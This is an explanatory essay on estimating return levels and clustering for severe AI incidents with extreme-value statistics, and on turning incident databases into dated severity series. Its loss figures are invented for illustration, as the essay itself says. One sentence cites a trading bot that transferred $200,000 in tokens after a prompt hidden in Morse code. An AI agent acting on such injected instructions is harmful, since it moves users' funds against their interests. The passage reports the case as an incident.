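# Return levels for severe AI incidents, and what clustering after a major incident does to them

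## What a return level says and what it assumes

A return level is the severity that events of some kind exceed once, on average, in a stated number of years, called the return period. The idea comes from flood engineering, and *Hundred years of return period* (Volpi, Fiori and colleagues, 2015) traces it to Fuller's 1914 work on American floods. A river should overtop a wall built to the 100-year level about once a century. Similarly, the ten-year return level for AI incidents is the severity we should expect an incident to exceed about once in ten years. Even a correct return level can understate the risk in the weeks after a major incident, because a return period averages over quiet years and bad ones. If severe incidents tend to cluster, the risk just after one of them is well above the average.

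An AI incident, roughly as public databases use the term, is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. People have collected thousands of these, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls incident analysis in AI safety nascent, and treats forecasting the frequency of future incidents as an extension of studying past ones. Nobody seems to have published a return level fitted to AI incident data, so the AI loss figures below are invented for illustration. The fits to real data use records of rivers, rainfall and share prices.

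### The tail above a threshold

In the constructed example, a register holds eight years of AI incidents, each with a loss in millions of dollars. Most losses are small and carry little information about the very large ones, so an analyst keeps only the incidents with losses above a high threshold, u, here $1 million. These 20 incidents are the exceedances, and their rate, λ, is 2.5 per year. An incident's excess is its loss minus the threshold, so a loss of $4 million has an excess of $3 million.

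The older alternative keeps only the worst incident of each year. Coles (2001), in *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values*, calls this wasteful because a bad year may have several events worse than the worst one in a mild year. In the constructed register, it would leave 8 values instead of 20.

The standard model for the excesses is the generalized Pareto distribution. For an incident that has already passed the threshold, the chance that its excess is greater than y is

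P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ, the scale, sets the typical size of an excess and ξ, the shape, governs how quickly very large excesses become rare.

Why this family and not some other? The argument starts from an older theorem about maxima. Take the largest of n independent draws from one distribution, with n large. If this maximum, suitably rescaled, settles down to any distribution at all, that distribution belongs to a single family, the generalized extreme value distribution, which has a location μ, a scale s and a shape ξ. Now write F(z) for the chance that one draw stays below z. The maximum stays below z only if every draw does, which has probability F(z)^n, and the theorem puts this close to exp{−[1 + ξ(z−μ)/s]^(−1/ξ)}. Take logarithms of both. For large z, F(z) is nearly 1 and its logarithm is nearly −(1 − F(z)), so the chance that a single draw exceeds z is about

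(1/n)[1 + ξ(z−μ)/s]^(−1/ξ).

Dividing the value of this expression at u + y by its value at u cancels the n and gives the generalized Pareto formula, with the same ξ and with σ = s + ξ(u−μ). The formula depends on nothing else about the original distribution, so it is useful to someone who does not know that distribution.

Coles credits the argument to Pickands's *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics* (1975). Pickands's method requires only a condition that holds for all common continuous distributions. Davison and Smith worked out the statistical practice in 1990. The method is an approximation that is good only for high thresholds, and using it beyond the worst incident on record assumes that the tail continues smoothly. Coles concedes this but replies that applications require extrapolation anyway and that nobody has proposed a more credible method.

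The sign of ξ matters more than anything else in the fit.

- If ξ is negative, severity has a ceiling, at u − σ/ξ. Coles found values between about −0.3 and −0.4 for extreme winter cold at Wooster.
- If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ), the exponential distribution. There is no ceiling, but each further σ of severity divides the chance by the same factor, about 2.7.
- If ξ is positive, there is no ceiling and the tail is heavy. Far out, each doubling of the severity divides the chance by about 2^(1/ξ), which for ξ = 0.5 is only 4. Coles's estimates were 0.184 for daily rainfall and 0.288 for movements of the Dow Jones index, though the second had a standard error of 0.258, so zero was quite compatible with the data.

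At ξ = 1 or above, the average excess, σ/(1−ξ) for smaller shapes, is infinite.

These calculations require severity to be measured as an amount, but AI incident records often don't measure it that way. The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates harms from 0 to 5, and *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) treats those ratings as ordinal, meaning that a 4 is worse than a 3 by an unspecified amount. One can still estimate a return period for incidents rated 4 or higher by counting how often they occur. But a scale σ in rating points means little, and a curve fitted to the ratings can't be used to estimate severities above 5. Losses, deaths or numbers of people affected would be better measures where they have been recorded.

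### From the tail to a level

The return-level formula now takes a few lines. Incidents above u occur λ times a year. Of these, a fraction [1 + ξ(x−u)/σ]^(−1/ξ) also exceed some higher severity x, so incidents above x occur

λ[1 + ξ(x−u)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

times a year. The T-year level, x_T, is the severity at which this rate equals 1/T. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives 1 + ξ(x_T−u)/σ = (λT)^ξ, and hence

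x_T = u + (σ/ξ)[(λT)^ξ − 1].

When ξ = 0, the formula becomes x_T = u + σ log(λT), where log is the natural logarithm. The product λT is the expected number of exceedances in T years. It must be greater than 1, because otherwise the level would fall below the threshold, where the model does not apply.

If σ is $2 million and ξ is 0.5 in the constructed example, the register should gain λT = 25 exceedances in ten years, and the 10-year level is 1 + 4 × (5 − 1) = $17 million. About one exceedance in 25 reaches that level. The table keeps u, σ and λ fixed and changes only the shape, ξ.

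| Shape ξ (constructed example) | 10-year level, $ million | 100-year level, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 5.7 | 7.7 |
| 0 | 7.4 | 12.0 |
| 0.5 | 17.0 | 60.2 |

With the negative shape, no loss can exceed $11 million. With ξ = 0.5, the 100-year level is about five times the level with ξ = 0, though the typical excess near the threshold is similar in both cases.

In Coles's rainfall record, 152 of 17,531 days exceeded a threshold of 30 millimetres, or about 3.2 days a year. Over 100 years λT is about 316, and with σ = 7.44 and ξ = 0.184 the formula gives a 100-year level of about 106 millimetres.

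### Why a 10-year level often fails to last ten years

It is tempting to read a 10-year level as a promise of ten safe years. To see what it does imply, suppose that exceedances are independent of one another. On any given day the chance of one is small, and when many such small chances are independent, the exceedances arrive very nearly as a Poisson process: the count in any period follows a Poisson distribution, and the gaps between exceedances follow an exponential one. Incidents above the 10-year level then arrive at a rate of 0.1 a year, so the expected number in ten years is one. The chance of none is e^(−1), or 37%, and the chance of at least one is

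1 − e^(−1) ≈ 63%.

The chance of two or more is 26%. None of these probabilities depends on T. For ocean waves, *Nearshore wave forecasting and hindcasting by dynamical and statistical downscaling* (2012) gives the same 63% chance of meeting a 100-year value in a random 100-year period.

Some hydrologists work in whole years and define the T-year level as the one that a year's maximum exceeds with probability 1/T. For the 10-year level, the chance of at least one such year in ten is then 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. The two conventions nearly agree for long return periods.

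### Independence, stationarity and complete recording

Matsinos (2024), in *Extreme-value Statistics*, names two assumptions behind the theory: all the measurements come from the same distribution, and they are statistically independent. Users of an incident database must also assume that it contains every incident above the threshold. These three assumptions fail for different reasons and cause different problems when they do.

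Independence means that one exceedance doesn't help predict when the next will come. In an example Matsinos takes from an older textbook, daily peaks of air pollution are dependent because whatever causes the pollution lasts for many days. A flaw in a widely used AI model could likewise cause repeated incidents until somebody fixes it. When exceedances cluster, *evgam* (2020), a paper on software for extreme-value models, multiplies λ in the return-level formula by the extremal index, a number between 0 and 1 that is lower when clusters are larger.

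Stationarity means that the statistical behaviour of a series does not change over time, but it does not require the observations to be independent. In Coles's definition, the first and second observations must have the same joint distribution as the 101st and 102nd, but the second may depend heavily on the first. A series of incidents can therefore be both clustered and stationary, provided the clusters arrive at unpredictable times and no decade is more prone to them than another. Volpi and colleagues think that much of the recent doubt about stationarity in hydrology comes from confusing stationarity with independence.

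The term "non-stationarity" can be confusing because it may refer to changes within a season or over decades. Towe, Tawn and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling the clustering of extreme events for short-term risk assessment*, attribute clusters of floods to "local non-stationarity", meaning that some winters are worse than others because of a weather condition that lasts the whole season. But in their basic model, each winter's condition is an independent random draw from the same distribution. The sequence of winters is therefore stationary in Coles's sense over the decades, even though the risk stays high throughout a bad winter.

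For AI, stationarity looks like the hardest of these assumptions to defend over any long period, since both the systems and the amount of use keep changing. Coles warns that a "1000-year level" is meaningful only if the process is stable, and prefers to speak of a level that, under current conditions, has a low probability of occurring in a given year. That wording seems better for AI incidents too. A trend can move the return period of the same flood peak between thousands of years and less than a decade, according to earlier work cited in *Return period analysis of weakly non-stationary processes with trends* (Calvani and Perona, 2026).

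A return level assumes that the people who keep the register have recorded every incident. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor, which uses language models to identify incidents. The two use different definitions and methods, so the gap between the counts doesn't measure how many incidents either one misses. According to the paper, AI harms are so systematically underreported that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a lower bound for most forms of harm.

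If the register in the constructed example includes only half of the incidents above $1 million, whatever their size, the true rate is 5 a year instead of 2.5, the true 10-year level is about $25 million, and the $17 million level has a return period of five years. If the register misses mainly the smaller exceedances, which is more likely when it depends on press coverage, the error is harder to predict. The count is too low, which lowers the estimated level, but the recorded excesses are larger on average than the true ones, which raises it.

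### An ordinary month and the month after an incident

If exceedances are independent, the chance of an incident above the 10-year level in a given month is about 1 in 120. The gaps between such incidents are then exponentially distributed, so the chance is the same in the month after one as in any other month.

Suppose now that, in the constructed example, a month with an incident above the 10-year level is followed by another such month 20% of the time, and that 1 month in 120 still has one over the long run. To keep that long-run rate, the chance of such an incident after a month without one must fall slightly, to 0.67%. One in five gaps between months with such incidents is then a single month long, and the rest average about twelve and a half years. The mean gap is still exactly 120 months.

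Volpi and colleagues prove that in any stationary process the mean time between exceedances is one divided by the exceedance probability, whether or not the exceedances are independent. Positive dependence makes the gaps more unequal but doesn't change their mean. The 10-year return period in the example is therefore correct, but someone who used it to estimate the risk in the month after an incident would get 0.83%, when the actual risk is 20%, 24 times as high.

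Over a long horizon the error is smaller and goes the other way. In the example, the chance of at least one such incident in the ten years after an arbitrary date is about 56%, compared with 63% under independence, because clustering the same number of incidents leaves more decades with none. The average wait from an arbitrary date rises to about 12.4 years. Volpi and colleagues found much larger effects in a simulated process with very strong correlation from one step to the next. For return periods of around five steps, the average wait from an arbitrary start was roughly eight times the average gap. When they started from an exceedance, with a return period of ten steps, the chance of another within that period rose to about 0.9.

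Using flood data from Devon, Towe and colleagues estimated how much more likely another extreme flood becomes in the rest of a season once one has occurred. On the river Harbourne, a 10-year flood in December made a 100-year flood in the rest of the season about three times as likely as usual, and a 1000-year flood in December made it about six times as likely. In one of their simulations, with a ceiling on severity, a 1-in-50-year event became more like a 1-in-2-year event after a 100-year event partway through the season. A model that ignored the hidden seasonal condition showed no increase. It also overestimated long-run return levels because it treated differences between seasons as a heavier tail, so a single fitted curve can overstate long-run risk while understating the risk soon after an extreme event.

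These multiples come from rivers and simulations, and there is no reason to expect the same ones for AI. For AI incidents, the 20% in the constructed example would have to be estimated from data on when incidents happened, which a fit to their severities leaves out. Self-exciting models, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events, are one way to use those dates.

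## Turning an incident database into a dated series of severe incidents

To fit a tail distribution and look for clusters, an analyst needs a list of incidents, each with one date and one severity. No AI incident database is already in that form, so the analyst has to decide what counts as one incident, which of its dates to use and how to measure its severity. The first two decisions often change the long-run return level only slightly, but they can create or remove most of the clustering.

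### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is an archive that human editors compile from news stories, court filings and other public documents. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, the subject of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, uses a language model to rate AIID's incidents. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software to find incidents in news from around the world. The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists cyberattacks with stated or credibly suspected use of AI. A few records are mandatory, such as the collision reports that California requires from every company testing autonomous vehicles on its public roads. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses these reports.

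| Source | One entry | Who selects it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An event or traceable episode of alleged harm or near harm | Human editors | Incident numbers up to at least 1828 in October 2026 |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | An AIID incident with ratings added | AIID's editors; a language model adds the ratings | 1,600 |
| OECD | A group of news articles about one incident or hazard | Language models | About 17,600 in mid-September 2026 |
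| *AI Hacking Incidents* | One attack operation | The site's compilers, from published reports | 289 by 17 November 2026 |
| Abraham and colleagues | One collision in California | Nobody: companies must report every collision within ten days | 793 |

These sizes are not comparable. The MIT tracker holds AIID's own incidents, so adding the two totals would count the same incidents twice. The OECD total includes hazards, events that could plausibly lead to harm but haven't yet. Its entries for mid-September 2026 included a call from the heads of AI companies to slow down and a warning from China's minister of state security about AI-driven espionage. Someone building a series of harms would have to drop the hazards and still check the entries labeled "incident", one of which concerns Iowa's plans for spending a legal settlement with Meta. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research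 Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell AIID's editors to treat such developments as later stages of the original event.

*AI Hacking Incidents* grades the evidence for 146 of its 289 attacks as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected. Only 57 of the attacks have two or more independent publishers as sources. An analyst could fit the series with and without the weaker grades to see whether the results change.

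Atherton and McGregor expect AIID to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. The bias towards spectacular events matters less for a tail fit than for a count of all incidents, because most of the incidents it leaves out are probably below the threshold. Severe harm inside private organisations is a bigger worry, since it may never reach a public source.

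### One harm, many reports

AIID calls a source document a report and the event it describes an incident. In October 2025 the database held 5,300 reports on 1,200 incidents. The 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied had 565 reports, or about 7.5 each.

Counting reports rather than incidents would produce clusters even if the incidents were independent. In a Poisson process, the variance of the monthly counts equals their mean. When Abraham and colleagues counted each vehicle incident once, in the month it happened, the variance was 1.2 times the mean, close to Poisson. Elsewhere they give ratios of 12 to 14, apparently from an analysis that counted press reports by publication date. Much of that excess may come from many outlets covering the same crash, so the higher ratios could make vehicle incidents look more clustered than they are.

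So the reports have to be linked to incidents, and there are two main ways to do it. AIID's editors search existing incidents by hand for the same companies, systems, places and court cases. If a new source describes a known event, they attach it to that event's record, and a later lawsuit or recall does not by itself start a new record. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the OECD uses software to find the ten existing entries whose summaries are most similar to the new one, and a language model to decide whether any of them belongs with it.

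The OECD's automated method adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. Major incidents stay in the news for much longer, so they are the most likely to be split into several entries. The extra entries would appear in the days and weeks after the incident, which is when someone studying contagion would look for new harm.

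Splitting one incident into two entries distorts the measured clustering much more than the return level. The constructed register has 20 losses above $1 million in eight years. Suppose the software splits three of them, so that each appears again a few days later. The rate λ rises from 2.5 to about 2.9 a year and, with the same σ and ξ, the 10-year level rises from $17 million to $18.4 million, which is a small error beside the other uncertainties. But the register now has about four gaps shorter than a week, where 20 independent incidents over eight years would have about one.

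AIID's "variants" create the opposite error. A variant is a separate event that involves the same AI system as a known incident, with substantially similar causes and harms. Editors can file it under the known incident instead of opening a new one, which suits an archive but loses information about clustering. If a flaw in one model harms people at five companies and the editors file four of the cases as variants, a series built from incident numbers contains one event instead of five. The estimated extremal index would then be too close to 1, understating how much the incidents cluster.

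Similar events close together in time can still count as separate incidents. In March 2026, two delivery robots crashed into bus shelters in Chicago two days apart. AIID lists the crashes as separate incidents, and the second would not qualify as a variant of the first because variants must involve the same system and the robots came from different companies.

Campaigns can also cause double counting. Atherton and McGregor allow one record for a whole fraud operation and another for a single case within it, if both are useful to people searching the archive. The victim's money would then appear twice in a series of losses. It seems best to keep one row for each harmful event and note any shared system, campaign or suspected cause in a separate column. The analyst can then decide how to group the rows, rather than inherit a grouping made for other reasons.

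### Which date to use

An incident has an event date, when it happened, and a disclosure date, when it became public. It also has a database-entry date, which depends on how soon an editor added it.

Atherton and McGregor want AIID's date field to hold the event date. If editors can't establish it, they use the date of the first known harm, then of the earliest event in a series, then of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation, then of the first public report, and as a last resort the publication date of their main source. AIID's dates therefore include some disclosure dates, and an analyst may have to read the underlying reports to identify them.

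Database-entry dates are the least useful for measuring harm. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists the 148 incidents that AIID added between the beginning of May and the end of July 2026. Fifteen of them, about a tenth, concern Kosovo. After noticing reports of AI-generated media around the country's election, Atherton looked more closely at the local press and worked backwards in time, collecting earlier cases that had received little or no attention abroad. These incidents happened between August 2025 and May 2026, but their entry dates make them look like a sudden wave. The fifteen entries account for more than a third of the increase over the 108 incidents in an earlier *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), which covered November 2025 to January 2026.

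Atherton warns against reading such concentrations as measures of how often harm occurred. Switching to event dates corrects for when the editor did the work, but not for where he chose to look. Nine of the fifteen Kosovo incidents happened between 30 April and 30 May 2026, shortly before a snap election on 7 June. This could well be a real cluster, since people have most reason to fake political videos just before a vote. But coverage of that period also prompted the search, so the record is probably most complete there.

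The rest of the batch was mostly old too. Of the first 122 incidents on the list, only 41 have event dates within the three months, and three have no date. Some dates are rough. A Somerset man's loss of £140,000 is dated 1 January 2020, which looks like a placeholder. Fourteen of the 119 dated incidents fall on the first of a month, compared with about four expected by chance. The entry on Google's alerts for the 2023 earthquake in Kahramanmaraş, Turkey, is dated three days before the earthquake. Rough dates matter little for an annual rate, but they matter for clusters within a week, so it would be safer to treat most first-of-the-month dates as accurate only to the month.

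Disclosure dates create clusters whenever one organisation announces several incidents together. All five entries for February 2024 in *AI Hacking Incidents* concern hacking groups' use of ChatGPT, and the date seems to be when they were announced together rather than when each operation took place. The disclosures that followed the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, raise the same problem.

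Suppose three of the losses in the constructed register happened in January, May and September of one year, and the company responsible disclosed them all in October. There are 20 exceedances in eight years whether we use event dates or disclosure dates, so neither λ nor the 10-year level changes. But the three incidents are four months apart by event date, close to the average gap of about five months, while by disclosure date they all fall in October.

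Event dates are the right choice for estimating the rate of harm or asking whether one incident makes another more likely. Disclosure dates are still worth keeping, because comparing the two is the only way to recognise a wave of reporting.

For autonomous vehicles, Abraham and colleagues found a mean reporting delay of 170 days. The distribution they fitted has a median of only about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports raises the mean a lot. They also seem to have measured the delay to every report, not just the first, so coverage of a trial two years later would lengthen it. Most incidents probably became public sooner than the mean suggests. Deepfake incidents since 2021 had a median delay of one day.

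Because of these delays, the latest months in an event-date series are always incomplete. The usual correction, called nowcasting, divides the count so far by the share of reports that should have arrived by now. Under the fitted distribution for vehicles, about 59% of reports arrive within 30 days, so three incidents from a month ago would become about five. The correction assumes that the delay doesn't depend on severity, which seems doubtful because a death probably reaches the press sooner than a scraped bumper. If so, the correction would overstate the number of recent severe incidents. It also estimates only how many incidents are missing, and a tail fit needs their severities too.

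### Why severity ratings don't fit the model

Most of the severity measures available for AI incidents are ratings. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* gives each incident a separate rating for each of ten types of harm, such as physical, financial and environmental, on a scale from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"). The scale builds on a taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. The tool that assigns the scores comes from *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025).

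The unknown distances between ratings matter because they decide the shape of the tail. Suppose that each rating is a quarter as common as the one below it. If each step up the scale adds the same amount of harm, the tail is exponential and the shape ξ is 0. Now suppose instead that each step multiplies the harm by m. After k steps the harm is m^k and the chance of reaching it is 4^(−k), so the chance of harm above x falls as x^(−log 4/log m). A generalized Pareto tail falls as x^(−1/ξ), which gives

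ξ = log m / log 4.

If each step in the ratings doubles the harm, the shape parameter ξ is 0.5. If each step multiplies the harm by ten, ξ is about 1.7 and the average excess is infinite. The ratings are the same either way, so we can't use them to determine ξ.

Fitting the model directly to severity scores of 1 to 5 implicitly treats the steps between scores as equal. The estimated ξ will also tend to be negative because the scale stops at 5, not because the harm that AI could do is limited. The model is also meant for continuous severities, but only two scores, 4 and 5, lie above a threshold of 3.

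The MIT scale's quantifiable criteria offer an indirect route. If a rating of 4 meant a loss between two stated amounts, an analyst could use the probability that the model assigns to that whole range. This would require raters to apply the boundaries consistently, and the evidence on that is not encouraging. In a pilot study reported in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently scored ten incidents on all ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final consensus at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. Replacing the language model with people therefore wouldn't obviously help, because the reports are often incomplete and the criteria leave a lot to judgement.

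Ratings can also change because the rating method has changed. In June 2025 the AI Incident Tracker (2025) moved from a scale of 0 to 10 to one of 1 to 5 and reclassified every incident, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative now plans to reclassify them all with a newer model. Anyone who counts incidents above a given rating should record which version the ratings came from.

Sometimes the rating measures the wrong thing. For their vehicle incidents, Abraham and colleagues used a field for national-security impact, which rated 72 of the 75 incidents negligible or minor, three substantial and none severe. The three included allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software, but not the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 or the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018. A threshold at "substantial" would therefore have excluded both deaths but kept the allegations. Abraham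 and colleagues more or less acknowledge this when they discuss the field's limits.

### What "concentration" means in the Lorenz-zonoid paper

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* comes closest to addressing whether ratings can show which kinds of harm have heavy tails. It applies a multidimensional version of the Gini index, a measure of inequality, to 1,498 incidents from the MIT tracker. Environmental harm has the highest concentration, at 0.461, followed by infrastructure (0.459), property (0.450), physical (0.438) and democracy-related harm (0.420). Malicious content has the lowest, at 0.359.

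The index measures how unevenly incidents are spread over the five rating levels, regardless of which level is worst, so it does not rank harms by how heavy their tails are. If every incident had the same rating, the index would be 0.462, whether that rating was "negligible" or "catastrophic". Environmental harm comes within 0.001 of this figure because almost all its ratings are negligible, not because a few terrible incidents caused most of the damage. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* has only one incident with a score above 1 for direct environmental damage.

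The paper also has a simpler measure that does increase as more incidents receive high ratings. Among direct harms, malicious content ranks highest on this measure and environmental harm lowest. According to the paper, higher concentration does not by itself mean greater severity, but the concentrated categories may still deserve closer attention when people set priorities. The plain counts are more useful for estimating a return level. Direct financial harm has 1,166 incidents at rating 1 and ten at rating 5, and ten is enough to estimate a rough rate of "catastrophic" financial incidents.

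### Money, deaths and people affected

Some AIID incident titles already give an amount of money. Atherton's batch includes a $13,000 extortion that used a cloned voice, $200,000 in tokens that a trading bot transferred after a prompt hidden in Morse code, and a deepfake investment scam that cost a pensioner in Ontario nearly $1 million.

Of the severity measures, money suits the model best, but the sums have to measure the same thing. Another title in the batch links an AI-powered platform to scam networks with $75 million in proceeds. That is about 75 times the Ontario loss, so including it could by itself determine the shape of the fitted tail. But the $75 million is the networks' income, and nobody has shown that they would have earned much less without the AI. An analyst would also have to convert currencies, adjust for inflation and deal with the many incidents that have no amount.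 Treating those as zero would be a mistake, and so would assuming that they resemble the rest, since the press is probably more likely to print a figure when it is large.

Death counts are easier to compare across countries and years. But most incidents cause no deaths and most fatal ones cause one or two, so many values are tied and a continuous model fits poorly near the bottom of the range. Near the top, the decision to include or exclude a single incident can dominate the fit. The batch includes a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school, in which an AI-enabled targeting system was reportedly involved. AIID's practical test for inclusion is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI, and outsiders may be unable to tell for a military strike.

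The number of people affected has the widest range and the least consistent meaning. In the same batch, Discord's automated moderation wrongly banned more than 8,000 users, and Google's earthquake alerts failed to send urgent warnings to millions. A ban from a chat service shouldn't count the same as a missed earthquake warning, so it seems better to fit a separate series for each kind of harm, even though each will be shorter. The MIT export's fields for numbers of people would be a place to start.

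### A test against California's collision reports

Even with sensible choices about units, dates and severity, a series built from press reports may not reflect how often incidents occur. Autonomous vehicles are one of the few cases where this can be checked, because California's collision reports don't depend on press interest. Abraham and colleagues compared monthly counts of vehicle incidents in AIID, which ranged from 0 to 4, with monthly counts of collisions that companies reported to the state, which went as high as 22.

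The correlation was 0.123. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting raised it to 0.199 at best, which was still not statistically significant. They also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", using the count and its recent trend. The two series gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would give 9.7%. Cohen's κ, the share of the possible improvement over chance that the series achieved, was therefore

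κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062,

or almost nothing. This is partly because AIID had no incidents at all in 46 of the months, while California had at least one collision in every month, so those 46 could never match. In the other 39 months the phases matched 13 times.

Abraham and colleagues say the overlap runs from January 2019 to February 2025 and lasts 85 months, but those dates span only 74. They evidently used 85 in the calculations, since they report that the 46 empty months are 54% of the total, and 46 would be 62% of 74. It is unclear where the other eleven months came from. Their analysis of the robotaxi company Cruise suggests that the series does start in January 2019, because it puts October 2023 at position 57, which is correct if January 2019 is position zero. Eighty-five months from that start would end in January 2026, eleven months after their AIID vehicle data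 stop. If they recorded the AIID count as zero in those extra months, some of the disagreement is an artefact. The correlation is imprecise in any case, since its 95% interval would run from about −0.09 to 0.33 with 85 independent months.

The result is also weaker evidence against using AIID for a series of severe incidents than it appears, because the two sources cover different events. The California reports include every collision, however slight, while journalists and AIID's editors select the notable ones. AIID's vehicle incidents also come from outside California, and some involve Teslas that a human was supervising. The two series could therefore disagree from month to month even if AIID had caught every serious crash in the state.

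A more worrying problem is that AIID can miss a drop in incidents after a major one. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet, and the company suspended its operations. Cruise's collision reports fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero. In AIID, the average number of vehicle incidents was slightly higher in the six months afterward than in the six months before, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to media coverage. The increase was far from statistically significant. Still, someone using only the AIID series would have seen no sign that Cruise's collisions had almost stopped, and might have mistaken the extra entries for a cluster.

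Abraham and colleagues still see some use in AIID. By reading the reports as well as counting them, they could identify Cruise's arrival in California in 2022 and its exit in 2023, both of which changed the amount of driving. This seems right, but it supports using AIID as a source of facts about particular events and does little to justify using the monthly counts.

A better test for tail fitting would match the two records crash by crash. A researcher could look in AIID for every California collision that caused an injury and calculate the share AIID includes at each level of severity. If AIID had 80% of the collisions with serious injuries and 5% of the minor ones, its monthly counts would correlate poorly with California's. But the database would support a fit with the threshold set at serious injury, once the analyst divided λ by 0.8.

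## Fitting the tail when severe incidents are few

So far the constructed register has held 20 losses above $1 million in eight years, and 20 is about the fewest that anyone should fit a tail to. Suppose the analyst now searches court filings and company accounts and finds 20 more, spread over the same range of sizes. The register then has n = 40 losses above u = $1 million, so λ is 5 a year. With σ = $2 million and ξ = 0.5 as before, the 10-year level rises from $17 million to

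1 + 4 × (√50 − 1) = $25.3 million.

A return level estimated from 40 losses could be very wrong. Software can compute the estimate in a second, but finding out how large the error could be takes more work.

### Choosing the threshold

If the threshold is too low, the data include many ordinary losses. These outnumber the severe ones, so the fitted curve follows them and may fit the largest losses badly. If the threshold is too high, too few losses remain to estimate anything. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, review more than 40 procedures for choosing a threshold and find none entirely satisfactory. They point out that in most data ordinary values shade gradually into extreme ones, so there is no correct threshold. An analyst can still look for a range of thresholds over which the answer changes little.

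Two standard plots help with this. Both rely on a property called threshold stability: if the excesses over u follow a generalized Pareto distribution, so do the excesses over any higher threshold v, with the same ξ and with scale σ + ξ(v − u). For ξ below 1, the average excess over v is therefore

e(v) = [σ + ξ(v − u)] / (1 − ξ),

which is a straight line in v. A mean-excess plot shows the average excess in the data at each threshold. In the constructed example it should rise from $4 million at a threshold of $1 million to $6 million at a threshold of $3 million. Where the threshold is too low, the plot curves, and the analyst looks for the point at which it straightens. Where it is too high, each average rests on a handful of losses, and the plot jumps whenever the threshold passes one of them. The jumps would be bad here. As Belzile, Dutang and colleagues (2022), in *A modeler's guide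 to extreme value software*, note, a heavy tail has finite moments only below order 1/ξ, so at ξ = 0.5 the variance of the excesses is already infinite and one huge loss can bend the whole right-hand side of the plot.

To make a parameter-stability plot, the analyst refits the model at a series of thresholds and plots each estimate of ξ with its confidence interval. The estimates drift while the threshold is too low and should level off once it is high enough. If the threshold is too high, the intervals become so wide that nearly any value of ξ looks acceptable. A flat stretch is also weaker evidence of a good threshold than it seems, because neighbouring estimates share most of their data.

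Belzile and Davison try many of the procedures on 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padova. Those based on the generalized Pareto model chose thresholds from about 14 to 53 millimetres, which left from 663 exceedances down to 34, and the estimates of ξ ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. The 100-year level varied only between 108 and 125 millimetres, because changes in the scale largely offset changes in ξ. Someone who wants a return level should therefore plot it against the threshold too, and worry less if ξ varies.

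Other results are more sensitive to the threshold. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) scored the severity of the errors that 21 language models made on 10,000 test questions. Larger models tended to have heavier tails when the threshold was chosen separately for each model, but had lighter tails when all models shared one fixed threshold. Wang thinks both findings are real, because larger models make fewer small slips but a higher share of their errors are outright fabrications. Comparisons of tails between AI systems therefore mean little unless the threshold is reported.

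Raising the constructed register's threshold to $3 million would leave only about 18 losses, just under the minimum of 20 that Belzile and Davison suggest. Collecting losses between, say, $500,000 and $1 million would be more useful, because it would show whether ξ stays near 0.5 when the fit includes them.

### Fitting the curve and checking it

The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the σ and ξ that make the recorded excesses y₁, …, yₙ most probable. In practice software maximises the logarithm of that probability,

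ℓ(σ, ξ) = −n log σ − (1 + 1/ξ) Σ log(1 + ξyᵢ/σ).

No formula gives the estimates, so the software has to search for them, and the search can fail. Belzile, Dutang and colleagues ran several packages on 1,000 simulated datasets with about 20 exceedances each. One package often failed when ξ was negative, so the estimates it did return were too high on average. Fitting the same data with two packages is an easy precaution.

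In large samples the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n, which here is 1.5/√40, or 0.24. The 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.96, so the data are compatible with a nearly exponential tail and with one so heavy that the average loss is barely finite. Halving the interval would take 160 losses, or 32 years at the present rate. These figures may be too optimistic, since Belzile and Davison warn that estimates can be badly biased in small samples and found that the estimates got worse once ξ reached 0.5.

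The analyst uses a quantile plot to check whether the model fits, since the stability plots do not show this. It plots the sorted losses against the values the fitted model predicts for the same ranks. If the fit is good, the points lie near the diagonal. If the threshold is too low, the small losses usually stay near the diagonal, but the largest losses, which matter most for a return level, move away from it. If the threshold is too high, the tolerance bands are so wide that every point falls inside them.

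With 40 losses, the bands are already very wide at the top. The model predicts a largest loss of about $23 million, but even if the model were exactly right, the largest of 40 losses would have a 95% chance of falling between $10 million and $156 million. A quantile plot of this register could reveal a terrible fit but couldn't distinguish a good fit from a mediocre one.

### An interval for the 10-year level

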